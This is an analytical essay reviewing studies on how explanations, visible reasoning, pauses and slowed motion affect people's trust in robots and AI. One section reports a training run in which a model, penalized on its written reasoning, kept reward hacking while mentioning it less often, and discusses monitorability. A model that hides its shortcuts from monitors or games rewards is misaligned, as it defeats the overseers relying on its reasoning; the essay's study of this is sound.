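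The robot made its recommendations using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method for planning under uncertainty. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the robot's actions, the probabilities of each action's effects, the observations its sensors can return, the probability of each observation in each state, and a reward. The robot's reward rose with the number of buildings searched and with the teammate's health, and fell with time. The robot used its sensor readings to estimate the probability of each state, then picked the action with the highest expected reward.

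Wang and colleagues generated explanations by inserting parts of this model into sentence templates. One kind gave the robot's confidence, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment." Another listed what the chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected. Some participants got only the recommendation. Because the explanations used the same numbers as the decision, they necessarily matched how the robot made it.

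Half the robots were always right. The others had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, and a made-up example shows how a confidence figure could expose this. Suppose half of all buildings are dangerous, and the robot believes its camera misses gunmen 5% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The microphone picks up hostile talk in 80% of dangerous buildings and 10% of safe ones. If the camera sees nobody and the microphone hears nothing hostile, Bayes' rule gives a 99% chance that the building is safe. If the microphone does hear hostile talk, the chance is

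(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8) = 71%

The robot would say "safe" in both cases, but a teammate who hears "71%" has a reason to put the gear on.

These are the results for the robot with the faulty camera:

| | No explanation | Confidence | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
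| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

The differences in how often people followed the robot were not significant, but the differences in how often they decided correctly were. We can use both rates to estimate how well people told right advice from wrong. A correct decision means following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so if the robot errs at rate e, and people follow it at rate f and decide correctly at rate c, they rightly overrule it in (c + e − f)/2 of all decisions. The robot's error rate was 16.7%. Without an explanation, people rejected about 43% of the wrong advice and followed about 78% of the right advice. With the confidence statement, they rejected about 72% and followed about 96%. These estimates are rough because teams that had to restart searched some buildings twice.

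This is good evidence for explanations, with some reservations. Almost a fifth of the people assigned to the confidence and sensor explanations left incomplete data, while nobody in the group without explanations did. The people who remained in the explanation groups may therefore have been more careful players. The researchers had also recruited the group without explanations in an earlier round.

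People's trust ratings are harder to justify than their decisions. Those who heard confidence statements rated the faulty robot's ability almost as high as the perfect robot's (6.15 versus 6.18). Wang and colleagues suggest that an unreliable robot becomes more useful when it helps its teammate decide when to believe it. That is a fair reason to be more willing to work with the robot, but not to think its camera works. Explanations had no significant effect on any measure when the robot was perfect.

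Longer explanations were not necessarily better. One sentence about confidence worked as well as three sentences of sensor readings. The same team also tested a message, the wordiest of all, that reported the chemical sensor and the camera but left out the microphone, and sometimes mentioned that protective gear would slow the person down. With this message and the faulty robot, people made the correct decision 74% of the time and completed 43% of missions, no better than with no explanation. They could learn that the camera was unreliable, but when it detected nobody, they still could not tell whether somebody was there.

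### Better decisions without better understanding

In the follow-up experiment, *Is It My looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), 61 students at a US military school each worked with eight versions of the robot, one per mission. This avoided the problem of comparing different groups of people. Each mission had 15 buildings, and the robot was wrong about three of them. Half the versions stated their confidence.

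| | No explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Felt understanding of the robot (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Tested understanding (0 to 1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |

Someone who always followed the robot's advice would have been right 80% of the time. Participants did worse than that without the confidence statement and better with it. The calculation used above implies that they accepted almost all of the wrong advice without the statement, whereas with it they rejected about two-thirds of the wrong advice and also followed slightly more of the right advice.

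Wang and colleagues point out that people who heard the confidence statement followed the robot 78.9% of the time, close to its 80% accuracy. That match is weak evidence of calibration by itself, because people who followed the robot equally often but at random would have made only 67% of their decisions correctly. Their actual rate of correct decisions, 85.1%, is better evidence. People also trusted the robot more when they followed it less, which shows that trust and reliance can move in opposite directions.

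In the test of understanding, people had to identify which of the robot's components needed repair. Those who heard confidence statements did worse, although they felt they understood the robot better. The researchers suggest that people without an explanation had to work out for themselves what was wrong with the robot, while the others could rely on the confidence number.

The confidence statement had the benefit that the argument for explanations predicts, even though it didn't reveal how the robot had reached its answer and gave participants nothing to check. Participants treated low confidence as a warning. This worked because the robot's confidence tended to drop when its sensors disagreed, which happened when it was wrong. The same kind of statement wouldn't help if a robot were just as confident in its mistakes. Even a good confidence figure is not enough for someone who needs to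 repair the robot.

Wrong advice was also fairly rare in both games. In the 2016 game, how often people followed the robot correlated at 0.957 with how often they were right, so an explanation could have looked helpful just by persuading people. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used a stricter set-up for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Participants judged eight answers to science and mathematics problems, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment, so someone who believed every answer would have earned only half the possible bonus.

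### Explanations from language models

A language model's explanation comes from the same system that produced the answer, and it can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong. In the two studies reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied more on answers that came with explanations, whether the answers were correct or incorrect.

Relying more on a model can still help if the model is usually right. Suppose explanations lead people to accept an extra ten of every hundred right answers and an extra ten of every hundred wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, people accept nine extra right answers for each extra wrong one. If it is right half the time, they accept equal numbers of extra right and wrong answers. Explanations that make people accept right and wrong answers alike more often are therefore least useful on the questions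 the model most often gets wrong, where people most need a warning.

*Critical or Compliant?* suggests why people can miss warning signs in a model's reasoning. Participants rated their trust and flagged errors in chains of reasoning, some of which contained planted errors. Whether they agreed with the model's answer affected their trust more than anything else did, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed and trusted more detected fewer errors.

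This is partly unsurprising, since a person who has noticed no error has less reason for distrust. But the argument for explanations depends on people judging the answer by the reasoning, and many participants seem to have judged the reasoning by whether they agreed with the answer. If someone already has a view on the question, agreement with the answer may be a sensible guide to whether it is right, and the explanation then adds little. People with no view have to find the flaw in the reasoning itself, which participants often failed to do.

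Omissions were the hardest errors to detect. Readers can look up a false statement if they doubt it, but to notice a missing step, they have to know that it belonged there. That may take nearly as much knowledge as answering the question.

### Chatbots that display their thinking

Many chatbots now show some "thinking" before they answer. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested how this affects people's impressions when they ask for help with personal problems. They analyzed responses from 234 people who had each described two problems to a chatbot, one about a habit such as skipping exercise and one about a difficult feeling such as guilt.

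Two of the three groups of participants saw a panel of "thinking" for five seconds before the advice appeared. In one group, the panel expressed emotional support, such as an aim to provide "a safe and supportive environment". In the other, it stressed expertise by referring to evidence-based strategies and psychological studies. The third group saw no thinking. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, generated the advice from the same instructions for all three groups.

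| Average score | No thinking | Emotional | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Emotional responsiveness (0 to 100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |
| Wish to use the chatbot again (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.36 | 4.24 |

Thinking that stressed the chatbot's expertise raised its score for understanding and trust by about ten points compared with no thinking (p = 0.033). Only one of the four items in that score was "I trusted the chatbot"; the other three were about whether it had understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. Stressing expertise did not significantly change how competent the chatbot seemed or how much people wanted to use it again. Emotional thinking made the chatbot seem warmer and more responsive, but did not significantly raise the score for understanding and trust.

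Cox and colleagues asked people to describe in their own words how the response had affected their willingness to follow the advice, but did not measure whether anyone followed it. One participant who had seen the expert version wrote, "It increased my willingness to follow with its professional nature." Others found the expert version cold and were less willing to act on it. Some who had seen no thinking said the chatbot had made no effort. These answers show that visible thinking can influence what people intend to do, but not how often it does or whether the intention lasts.

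The visible thinking also led some people to expect a detailed, personal response, but they received only a sentence or two of standard advice. One said that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". The groups that saw the thinking also waited five seconds longer, and people took the delay as a sign of effort, so part of the effect may have come from the wait.

The panel had no bearing on how good the advice was, which is the main point for calibration. The researchers had asked the model to state the chatbot's values and intentions and had explicitly told it not to preview the reply. Readers could learn that the chatbot aimed to rely on sound evidence, but not which evidence, so they had nothing to check and any extra trust rested on the chatbot's description of itself.

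Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues that came closer to measuring reliance. In a loan approval task, an AI assistant that explained itself in conversation increased people's understanding and trust more than a traditional explanation did. It also increased their over-reliance on its recommendations.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the answer. The reconnaissance robot's explanations were faithful by design, and the thinking panels in the chatbot experiment were not meant to be. The reasoning that a modern language model writes before answering, called its chain of thought, falls in between, because the model uses this text to work towards its answer but the text is only part of the computation.

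Training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete account of what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks, shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended, was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

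Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives more detail from a small run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in hacking-related words.

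Suppose a model takes a shortcut in one task in ten, and never mentions one that it didn't take. A user reads the reasoning for a task and finds no shortcut in it. With 11.2% of shortcuts unmentioned, the chance that the model took one anyway is

(0.1 × 0.112) / (0.1 × 0.112 + 0.9) = 1.2%

If 36.4% of shortcuts go unmentioned, the chance that clean-looking reasoning hides one is 3.9%, about three times the earlier figure. Clean-looking reasoning is still a good sign in this example, but the user can't see that anything has changed.

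People who use a model's stated reasons as evidence should therefore trust admissions more than reassurances. If a model writes that it guessed or skipped a test, that is probably true, because training seldom rewards inventing such an admission. Reasoning that contains only good reasons is weaker evidence, and weaker still if developers have trained the model on how its reasoning looks. Dragan and Popa present the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

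We can't infer from the accident how often ordinary chatbots hide their reasons from users, because it involved one small run and shortcuts in training tasks are a special kind of behavior. But some models may be well able to hide their reasons. Cheng notes that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the test did not exist yet.

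Faithfulness may be the wrong standard. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that for most practical purposes written reasoning doesn't have to be faithful, as long as an observer can use it to identify what matters about the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The robot's confidence statement fits this view because it improved people's decisions while telling them almost nothing about how the robot worked. The Google accident is a problem even by this standard, because the shortcuts continued and the reasoning became less useful for detecting them.

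People asking a model for advice use its explanations differently from people monitoring it for misconduct. A monitor can learn a great deal from one incriminating sentence, but someone asking whether they have the right tax form needs reasons that bear on the form. Even sincere reasons may be mistaken, as when the reconnaissance robot faithfully reports that its camera detected no gunmen but there are gunmen in the room.

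### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Defenders of explanations can accept all of this evidence and reply that it mostly concerns explanations that are hard to check. Testing whether a cake is done with a skewer takes seconds, while baking another takes an hour. If an explanation makes the answer to a hard question easy to check, people have good reason to check it. They don't need to know whether the machine really reasoned that way, because how it found a proof, for example, doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

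Checking has to compete with two alternatives, accepting the answer and doing the task oneself. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, r the cost of redoing the task, c the cost of checking and d the chance that a check catches an error. If redoing the task always gives the right answer, and checks never reject a right one, the expected costs are:

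- accept the answer: pL
- redo the task: r
- check, and redo the task if the check fails: c + p(1 − d)L + pdr

A user asks a chatbot which form to file. The answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, filing the wrong form wastes 60 minutes, and finding the right one unaided takes 10. Accepting the answer unchecked wastes 12 minutes on average. If the chatbot cites a rule that takes two minutes to look up, and looking it up catches 90% of errors, checking is the best option, at an average of 5 minutes. That total includes 2 minutes for the lookup, 1.2 for the errors it misses, and 1.8 for finding the right form when it catches an error. If the lookup takes ten minutes, the average rises to 13, and the user would do better to ignore the explanation and find the form unaided.

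*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* supports this account. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Readers can use sources to check an answer, and can notice a contradiction without consulting anything else. The robot's sensor readings helped in a similar way, since a teammate could see at a glance that they conflicted when the camera detected no threat but the robot picked up a hostile conversation.

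Neither aid is completely dependable. Sources help only if they are accurate and relevant, as the paper notes, and a list of references may reassure people who never open them. If a model learned to write more coherent explanations without giving more correct answers, people would lose inconsistencies as a cue to its errors. Designers can push people to check, for instance by making them commit to their own answer first, but that also takes time.

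Omissions are the harder problem for this defense, because looking up a cited rule won't reveal an exception the chatbot left out. If many errors are omissions, the two-minute check might catch only 30% of all errors. The expected time then rises to 2 + 8.4 + 0.6 = 11 minutes, and the user is again better off finding the form without help.

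## Robots that move more slowly when trust falls

People need time to check a robot's work, and a moving robot may not give them enough. A cook, for example, has to check that the robot has a firm grip on an egg before it carries the egg over the floor. The robot can make such checks easier by deliberate pacing, which means choosing to move, act or answer more slowly than it could.

Slower motion can give people time to step in. A robot arm that moves at 0.5 meters per second covers the last meter to the counter in two seconds. At 0.4 meters per second it takes two and a half, which may be just long enough for the cook to notice a loose grip and press the stop button. The cook may also take the slower pace as a sign that the robot is unsure. And slower motion can be safer or steadier, however the cook interprets it. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so an arm at 80% of its normal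 speed carries 64% of its usual kinetic energy into a collision.

A robot can provide one of these benefits without the others. A robot that is always slow gives the cook time but signals nothing, because its pace never changes. A half-second pause might signal doubt but be too short for anyone to act on. So when people do better with a slower robot, the reason isn't obvious unless the researchers varied time, signal and steadiness separately.

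### How Trust-Aware Conservative Control works

Anqi Xu's Trust-Aware Conservative Control (2016) slows a robot down when its supervisor's trust drops. Xu designed it for vehicles that follow a boundary, such as a coastline or the edge of a road, while a supervisor watches and can take over the steering. Xu wanted the slowdown to look like hesitation and so prompt the supervisor to help. The vehicle also learns from each takeover by adjusting its tracking until its steering matches the supervisor's.

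To decide how a cautious robot should drive, Xu reviewed reports of aggressive driving. The main factors in fatal crashes were breaking limits, such as by speeding or tailgating, and moving unexpectedly, such as by changing lanes suddenly. A cautious robot should therefore drive more slowly and steer more smoothly.

The robot needs a running estimate of the person's trust, which a statistical model called OPTIMo updates every three seconds on a scale from 0 to 1. The model combines the robot's measure of how well it is tracking the boundary with whether the person is steering, whether they have pressed a button to report more or less trust, and how they rated their trust after earlier sessions. Xu trained a separate model for each person.

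The robot then calculates a "trust shift", δ, by comparing the latest estimate t̂ₖ with the five before it, which cover 15 seconds:

- if trust has just fallen, δₖ = t̂ₖ − max(t̂ₖ₋₅, …, t̂ₖ₋₁)
- if trust has just risen, δₖ = t̂ₖ − min(t̂ₖ₋₅, …, t̂ₖ₋₁)
- if trust has not changed, δₖ = δₖ₋₁

Xu compared trust with a recent extreme because of the peak-end rule, the psychological finding that people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. The 15-second window matched the average gap between interventions in an earlier study.

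The robot turns caution on and off at two thresholds set for each person. From each person's training sessions, Xu took the largest negative trust shift during each spell of manual steering, and the largest positive shift between that spell and the person's next report of increased trust. Xu used the median of the negative shifts as the threshold for turning caution on, and the median of the positive shifts as the threshold for turning it off. Because the first threshold is a median, the robot would have become cautious in only about half of those spells.

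While caution is on, the robot changes its speed v and its steering command s:

- v′ = Γv
- s′ₖ = a·s′ₖ₋₁ + (1 − a)·sₖ, where a = e^(−Δ/τ)

Here Γ is the fraction of normal speed, Δ is the time between commands, and τ sets how heavily the robot smooths its steering.

For example, a robot's last five trust estimates might be 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.64, and its new estimate 0.60. Because trust has just fallen, the robot subtracts the highest of the five earlier values and gets 0.60 − 0.72 = −0.12. If this person's threshold is −0.08, the robot slows down. With Γ at 80%, a 10-second stretch now takes 12.5 seconds. If the next two estimates are 0.63 and 0.66, the shifts from the low of 0.60 are +0.03 and +0.06. With an upper threshold of 0.05, the robot returns to full speed when the estimate reaches 0.66, although trust is still below its earlier peak.

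The smoothing matters as much as the speed because it limits the effect of a single bad frame. The robot's camera supplied ten frames a second. If the robot issued one command per frame and τ was half a second, a would be about 0.82, so a blurred frame that produced a sharp turn command would move the steering less than a fifth of the way there. But the robot would also respond late to real bends, taking half a second to get 63% of the way into a turn.

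This design responds to sudden drops in trust but can miss a gradual loss. If trust fell by 0.01 at every update, the shift would never go beyond −0.05. Trust could drop from 0.70 to 0.30 in two minutes without the robot in the example slowing down.

The method also does little about overtrust, which Xu left for later work. A supervisor who is looking elsewhere doesn't intervene or report a loss of trust. The robot may still slow down if it detects that it is tracking poorly, because the trust estimate includes tracking performance. But if it confidently follows the wrong road while nobody is watching, the method doesn't slow it down. Xu's robot also responds only after trust falls, whereas some later robots order their tasks to build trust in advance.

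### The drone study and the car trial

Xu tested the method with 46 people from McGill University's computer science school, most of them graduate students in robotics. They supervised a simulated drone as it followed highways, forest paths and coastlines in satellite images. After the sessions that trained their trust models, they worked with three versions of the drone in varying order. One slowed to 80% speed when caution turned on, one slowed to 60% and smoothed its steering more heavily, and one never slowed. Participants knew that some versions would react to their trust, but not which ones, and the display did not show when caution was on.

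Twelve of them later tried the method in a self-driving car at the Canadian Space Agency, on a one-kilometer gravel circuit with a ditch, narrow passages and parked cars. They sat in the passenger seat with a gamepad for two sessions, one with the 80% version and one with the version that never slowed.

| Average compared with no slowing | Drone, 80% speed | Drone, 60% speed | Car, 80% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
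| Task performance | More coverage | More coverage | Faster completion |
| Interventions | Fewer | Fewer | About the same |
| Perceived collaboration | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Trust | Higher | Lower | Higher |

None of these individual differences was statistically significant. Xu's two hypotheses were that the 80% version would rank highest on performance and interventions combined, and highest on perceived collaboration and trust combined.

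The drone study's second hypothesis held. Rankings of collaboration and trust differed clearly among the three versions (p = 0.003), and a follow-up test favored the 80% version. Support for the first hypothesis was weaker, because the 80% version ranked highest but the differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061). Xu counted both hypotheses as confirmed.

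In the car, neither result was significant (p = 0.564 for performance and interventions, p = 0.248 for collaboration and trust). If nobody's scores tied, these p-values mean the slowing car came out ahead for 7 of the 12 people on the first ranking and 8 of the 12 on the second. These results are compatible with a real benefit or none.

The slower drone covered more ground even though the sessions had a time limit. Its slow spells were short, and time spent going the wrong way adds no coverage. Xu suggests that the hesitation prompted people to step in quickly, which made mistakes easier to correct. Several participants gave a different reason, saying they liked that the drone followed the curvy coastline without turning in and out of every inlet. That sounds like a benefit of smoother steering rather than of signaling doubt.

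The drone always slowed down and smoothed its steering at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. It also included no drone that became cautious at random moments or steered more smoothly throughout, so we don't know whether the robot needed to track trust. A drone that always steered more smoothly might have done just as well.

Many people recognized that the 60% version was trying to work with them, but its extreme slowness and delayed reactions frustrated them, and they trusted it least. So a robot can seem cooperative and still lose trust, and more caution isn't always better.

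The trust estimates were also rough. In the drone study they typically differed from people's own ratings by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than the drop in the example above. A constant error cancels when the robot subtracts one value from another, but errors that vary from moment to moment don't, and they could turn caution on or off for no good reason. In the car, where Xu reused the models from the drone study, the typical error rose to 0.21.

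The car's faster completion is hard to interpret because passengers set its target speed themselves, up to 20 km/h, so anyone who felt more comfortable could finish sooner by choosing a higher speed. Passengers were often uneasy because the car was worth over a million dollars, and many began at 2 to 6 km/h. But one participant reported feeling unusually comfortable even after realizing "pretty late that I was not actually in control". Although Xu presents this comment as praise, it could equally describe a passenger who had stopped paying attention.

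Neither study shows whether trust became more accurate. Xu treated fewer interventions as less work for the supervisor, which is reasonable if the robot needed less help. But the analysis did not separate necessary interventions from unnecessary ones, so it can't show whether slowing helped people judge when to intervene or just made them more willing to leave the robot alone.

### Pauses that direct attention

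A robot can also slow down at one chosen moment. People taking an object from a robot watch its hand, so they miss anything its gaze is meant to convey. In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication* (2014), Admoni, Dragan and colleagues used a short delay to get people to look at the robot's head.

In the experiment, 32 people took five colored blocks from a two-armed robot called HERB and sorted each into a blue or a yellow box. As a person grasped a block, HERB turned its head towards one box as a suggestion. HERB let go of each block at once for half the participants, but for the others it held on to the two test blocks for an extra second, until its head had finished turning. The last block was 70% one color, and HERB always looked at the box for the other color.

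In the delay group, 10 of the 16 people (63%) followed that odd suggestion, compared with 3 of the 16 (19%) in the group without a delay. The delay also doubled the time people spent looking at HERB's head, from about 25 seconds to 51.

The delay worked partly by making people notice the suggestions. Twelve people in the delay group realized that HERB was making suggestions, compared with six in the other group. But among those who realized it, 10 of 12 complied after a delay and only 2 of 6 without one. If the delay had worked only by making people notice, about 4 of the 12 should have complied. Admoni and colleagues suggest that people thought the delay was purposeful and so gave more weight to the suggestion. They didn't measure whether people saw the delay this way, and the comparison could easily be misleading because only six people noticed the suggestions without a delay.

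This result is worrying for calibration because HERB had no good reason for its suggestion. The researchers made the suggestion counterintuitive so that they could tell when people were following the robot. Pausing made people more likely to follow the robot's cue, and it would presumably do the same if the robot were looking at the wrong shelf. Designers who use pauses this way need to be confident that the cue is worth following.

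### What people infer from timing

People also draw conclusions about a robot from how it times its movements. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) showed people online a robot arm carrying a cup along the same path with different timings. In an open-ended study with 61 people, many described the robot as careful, cautious, deliberate, hesitant or indecisive. Some of these words suggest skill and others a lack of it, and the researchers had difficulty identifying the exact boundary between the two.

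Forty people then rated four versions of the robot's motion: fast or slow, each with or without a pause. Pausing made the robot seem less confident and less competent. Moving slowly throughout made it seem less confident but hardly changed how competent it seemed. The versions with a pause took no longer overall than those without, so people were reacting to the pause itself rather than to any extra time.

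This gives some support to Xu's choice to slow the robot without stopping it, since a steady slowdown may let a robot look unsure without looking incapable. But in a further test with 40 people, ratings of confidence and competence fell as the number of speed changes rose, and a robot that keeps switching its caution on and off changes speed more often. Of the patterns that included a speed change, starting fast and ending slow was rated best. People didn't hold the slowing against the robot when they could see a purpose in it, and participants often explained that the arm was slowing down to hand over the object smoothly.

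Zhou and colleagues also proposed a mathematical model of how people infer confidence. An observer sees a timing T and judges how likely each possible level of confidence θ is, using Bayes' rule:

P(θ | T) ∝ P(T | θ) · P(θ), where P(T | θ) ∝ e^(−λC)

The cost C is what the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, and λ sets how strongly the observer expects the robot to choose low-cost timings. For confidence, the cost combines the total time with the uncertainty left at the end:

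C = k · (total time) + 1/q_end

q_end = q_start + Σ Δtᵢ · q_obs / (1 + r·|vᵢ|)

Here q is precision, the inverse of variance, so a high q means the robot has little uncertainty about its situation. The constant k is the penalty for taking longer. The sum adds up the information the robot gains from its sensors along the way, where q_obs is the rate of gain when the robot is standing still and r is how much its speed |vᵢ| reduces the precision of its observations.

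An observer who sees a robot pause should suspect that it is unsure, because an unsure robot gains much more from pausing than a confident one. Suppose a confident robot starts with a precision (the inverse of variance) of 1 and an unsure robot starts with 0.5. Each adds 0.1 to its precision if it keeps moving and 0.5 if it pauses to look, with the total time unchanged. Pausing cuts the confident robot's final variance from 0.91 to 0.67, a reduction of 0.24, and the unsure robot's from 1.67 to 1.00, a reduction of 0.67.

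The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's average ratings of confidence across eight timings. The researchers had tuned the model to those same ratings, but tuning it to random data gave a correlation of only about 0.3, so it probably captures a real pattern in the ratings. However, the model assumes that every robot stops for a reason, which leaves out the obvious possibility that the robot is broken.

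*Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions* describes an online experiment in which 167 people imagined they had taught a robot a task. The robot's arm movements and gaze systematically affected how confident and eager to learn it seemed.

### Hesitating over a shared object

People can recognize a robot's hesitation without benefiting from it. In *What should a robot do?*, Moon (2012) studied what happens when a person and a robot reach for the same thing at the same time. People often start to reach, hesitate and pull back in this situation. Moon recorded these movements, identified their typical acceleration pattern and programmed a robot arm to reproduce it.

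People recognized the robot's movement as hesitation, both when watching it and when working beside it. But compared with the abrupt stops typical of industrial robots, hesitation did not significantly change people's view of the robot or the team's performance. An abrupt stop already avoided the collision, so perhaps people had little use for knowing that the robot was hesitating.

Five years later, Moon got better results in *Negotiating with robots* from a robot that hesitated interactively. It adjusted its movement to the person's in real time, so the two could settle without words who would go first. The pairs resolved conflicts faster and did significantly better at the task, with no loss of safety. One plausible reason is that people could now act on the robot's hesitation, since it could give way if they pressed on and go ahead if they held back. Moon, Hashmi and Van der Loos (2021)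 accept in *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* that the right response to such a conflict depends on the situation.

A gesture that works on one robot may fail on another. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) presents recordings of dancers guiding a robot arm towards a Jenga tower with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy, and making the same reach with their own arms. The researchers limited the recordings to particular bodies and settings because how observers interpret hesitant motion depends heavily on both.

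### Movements that look uncertain

Xu's robot slows down when a person's trust falls. It could instead slow down when it is unsure, to warn the person. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot may seem more certain and capable than it is if it moves the same way every time. They worked out which movements make a robot arm look uncertain, and in what way.

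Their method splits the velocity of the robot's hand into a part directed at the target and a part that circles it. If v is the velocity and ĝ is a vector of length one that points from the hand to the target, then

ρ = v · ĝ

is the rate at which the hand closes in. The hand approaches when ρ is positive and retreats when it is negative. When ρ is zero, the hand is either pausing or moving around the target to view it from another side, which Bector and colleagues call probing. They add a twitch, in which the arm tilts or shivers while the hand stays in place.

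They combined these movements into four animations of an arm approaching an object, and asked 55 people what state the robot was in.

| Intended state | Pauses | Retreats | Peak approach acceleration | Other movement | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1 | 0 | 0.10 m/s² | None | 47 |
| Curious | 2 | 0 | 0.09 m/s² | Looks from side to side | 29 |
| Hesitant | 5 | 3 slow | 0.05 m/s² | None | 34 |
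| Fearful | 4 | 1 abrupt | 0.10 m/s² | Shivers | 38 |

Participants chose the intended answer most often for each animation, although they saw all four together and could have matched some labels by elimination. Fourteen people mistook the hesitant robot for a fearful one, and 13 mistook the curious robot for a hesitant one.

In a second part, participants compared pairs of animations that differed in a single feature. Longer pauses made the hesitant robot look more hesitant (36 people against 5) and the fearful robot look more fearful (37 against 6). A gentler approach also strengthened both impressions. Neither feature changed how curious the curious robot looked, but wider movements to look around the object did. Retreating was an especially clear sign of hesitancy, and 54 of the 55 participants chose the arm that retreated more often. So people can see from a robot's slowness that something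 is holding it back, but they need other movements to work out what it is.

The designers set every movement by hand to make these robots look uncertain. The system can't yet choose movements to match what a robot knows, so a viewer may read the motion as intended and still learn nothing about how certain the robot is.

### Telling caution from malfunction

Admoni and colleagues warn that people might see a delay as a sign that the robot is broken if nothing else draws their attention. Even with HERB's head turning in front of them, a few participants simply concentrated on pulling the block out of its hand. People can also make the opposite mistake. When a robot froze for 15 seconds in the tangram experiment described earlier, some participants assumed that it was processing. Someone who mistakes caution for a fault may take over needlessly, and someone who mistakes a fault for caution may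 wait when they should step in. (A chatbot that pauses before answering leaves its user with a similar puzzle.)

A robot's movements during a stop can help an observer tell caution from a fault. Suppose half of a robot's stops are cautious and half are faults, and it turns its camera towards the object in 80% of the cautious stops but only 10% of the faulty ones. If the camera turns, the chance that the robot is being cautious is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. Based on the stop alone, the chance would be 50%. The movement helps only if faults rarely produce it and the observer knows what it means.

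Passersby usually don't know why a robot has stopped. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a robot that looked like a delivery vehicle to a university campus and had it stop in front of a puddle with leaves in it, as if unsure whether to continue. A pair of lenses flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them could read what the problem was. Two researchers secretly controlled the robot.

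In 15.5 hours, individuals or groups helped the robot 29 times. Based on the researchers' traffic counts, roughly 13,000 people walked past. Of 21 people who noticed the robot but left without helping, nine hadn't realized it needed help. Another nine thought it might be stuck but didn't help, often because it was someone else's property or because they expected staff to come. Some looked around for the person in charge.

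Adding gestures didn't help much. The researchers gave the robot a flagpole that waved and nodded, and two people took this for a greeting. They then added a two-note beep, which three people understood as a call for attention or a warning not to bump into the robot. No one took the flag for a request for help until the beep accompanied it, and even then most people did not. Lab studies may therefore overstate how well people can interpret a robot's movements, because their participants know they are there to watch the robot.

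Those who read the explanation reacted warmly. In interviews with 24 of the helpers or groups, ten people said they trusted the robot more because it had been uncertain, six said it made little difference and one trusted it less. Some had sound reasons, such as approving of a robot that admits doubt and asks for help. Other reasons were mistaken. Five people thought the robot was using the encounter to improve, and one expected it to solve the same problem alone next time, but the researchers were driving it by remote control and it had learned nothing from the answers.

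## Delays before an AI system answers

A cook asks a chatbot how long to roast a stuffed chicken, and ten seconds pass before any text appears. The cook usually can't tell whether the model is working through the problem, the company's servers are busy, or a designer added the pause on purpose.

The delay may suggest effort and make the answer seem more carefully considered. It may instead suggest incompetence, since a computer should find a roasting time at once. Or it may give the cook time to think, for instance to remember how long the last chicken took.

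A delay should raise trust if people take it as a sign of effort and lower trust if they take it as a sign of incompetence. Neither interpretation should help them tell right answers from wrong ones, because it makes both look better or both look worse. If the delay gives people time to think, they should get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their trust could rise or fall depending on how good the answers are.

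Suppose that without a delay, the cook accepts 70% of the chatbot's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The table gives made-up figures for each effect.

| What the delay does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions if the chatbot is right 80% of the time | Correct decisions if it is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no delay) | 70% | 50% | 66% | 58% |
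| Signals effort | 80% | 60% | 72% | 56% |
| Signals incompetence | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Gives time to think | 80% | 40% | 76% | 68% |

A delay that signals effort improves decisions when the chatbot is usually right, as do explanations that make people accept every answer more readily. Researchers who find better decisions after a delay therefore need to analyze right and wrong advice separately before attributing the improvement to users' extra thought.

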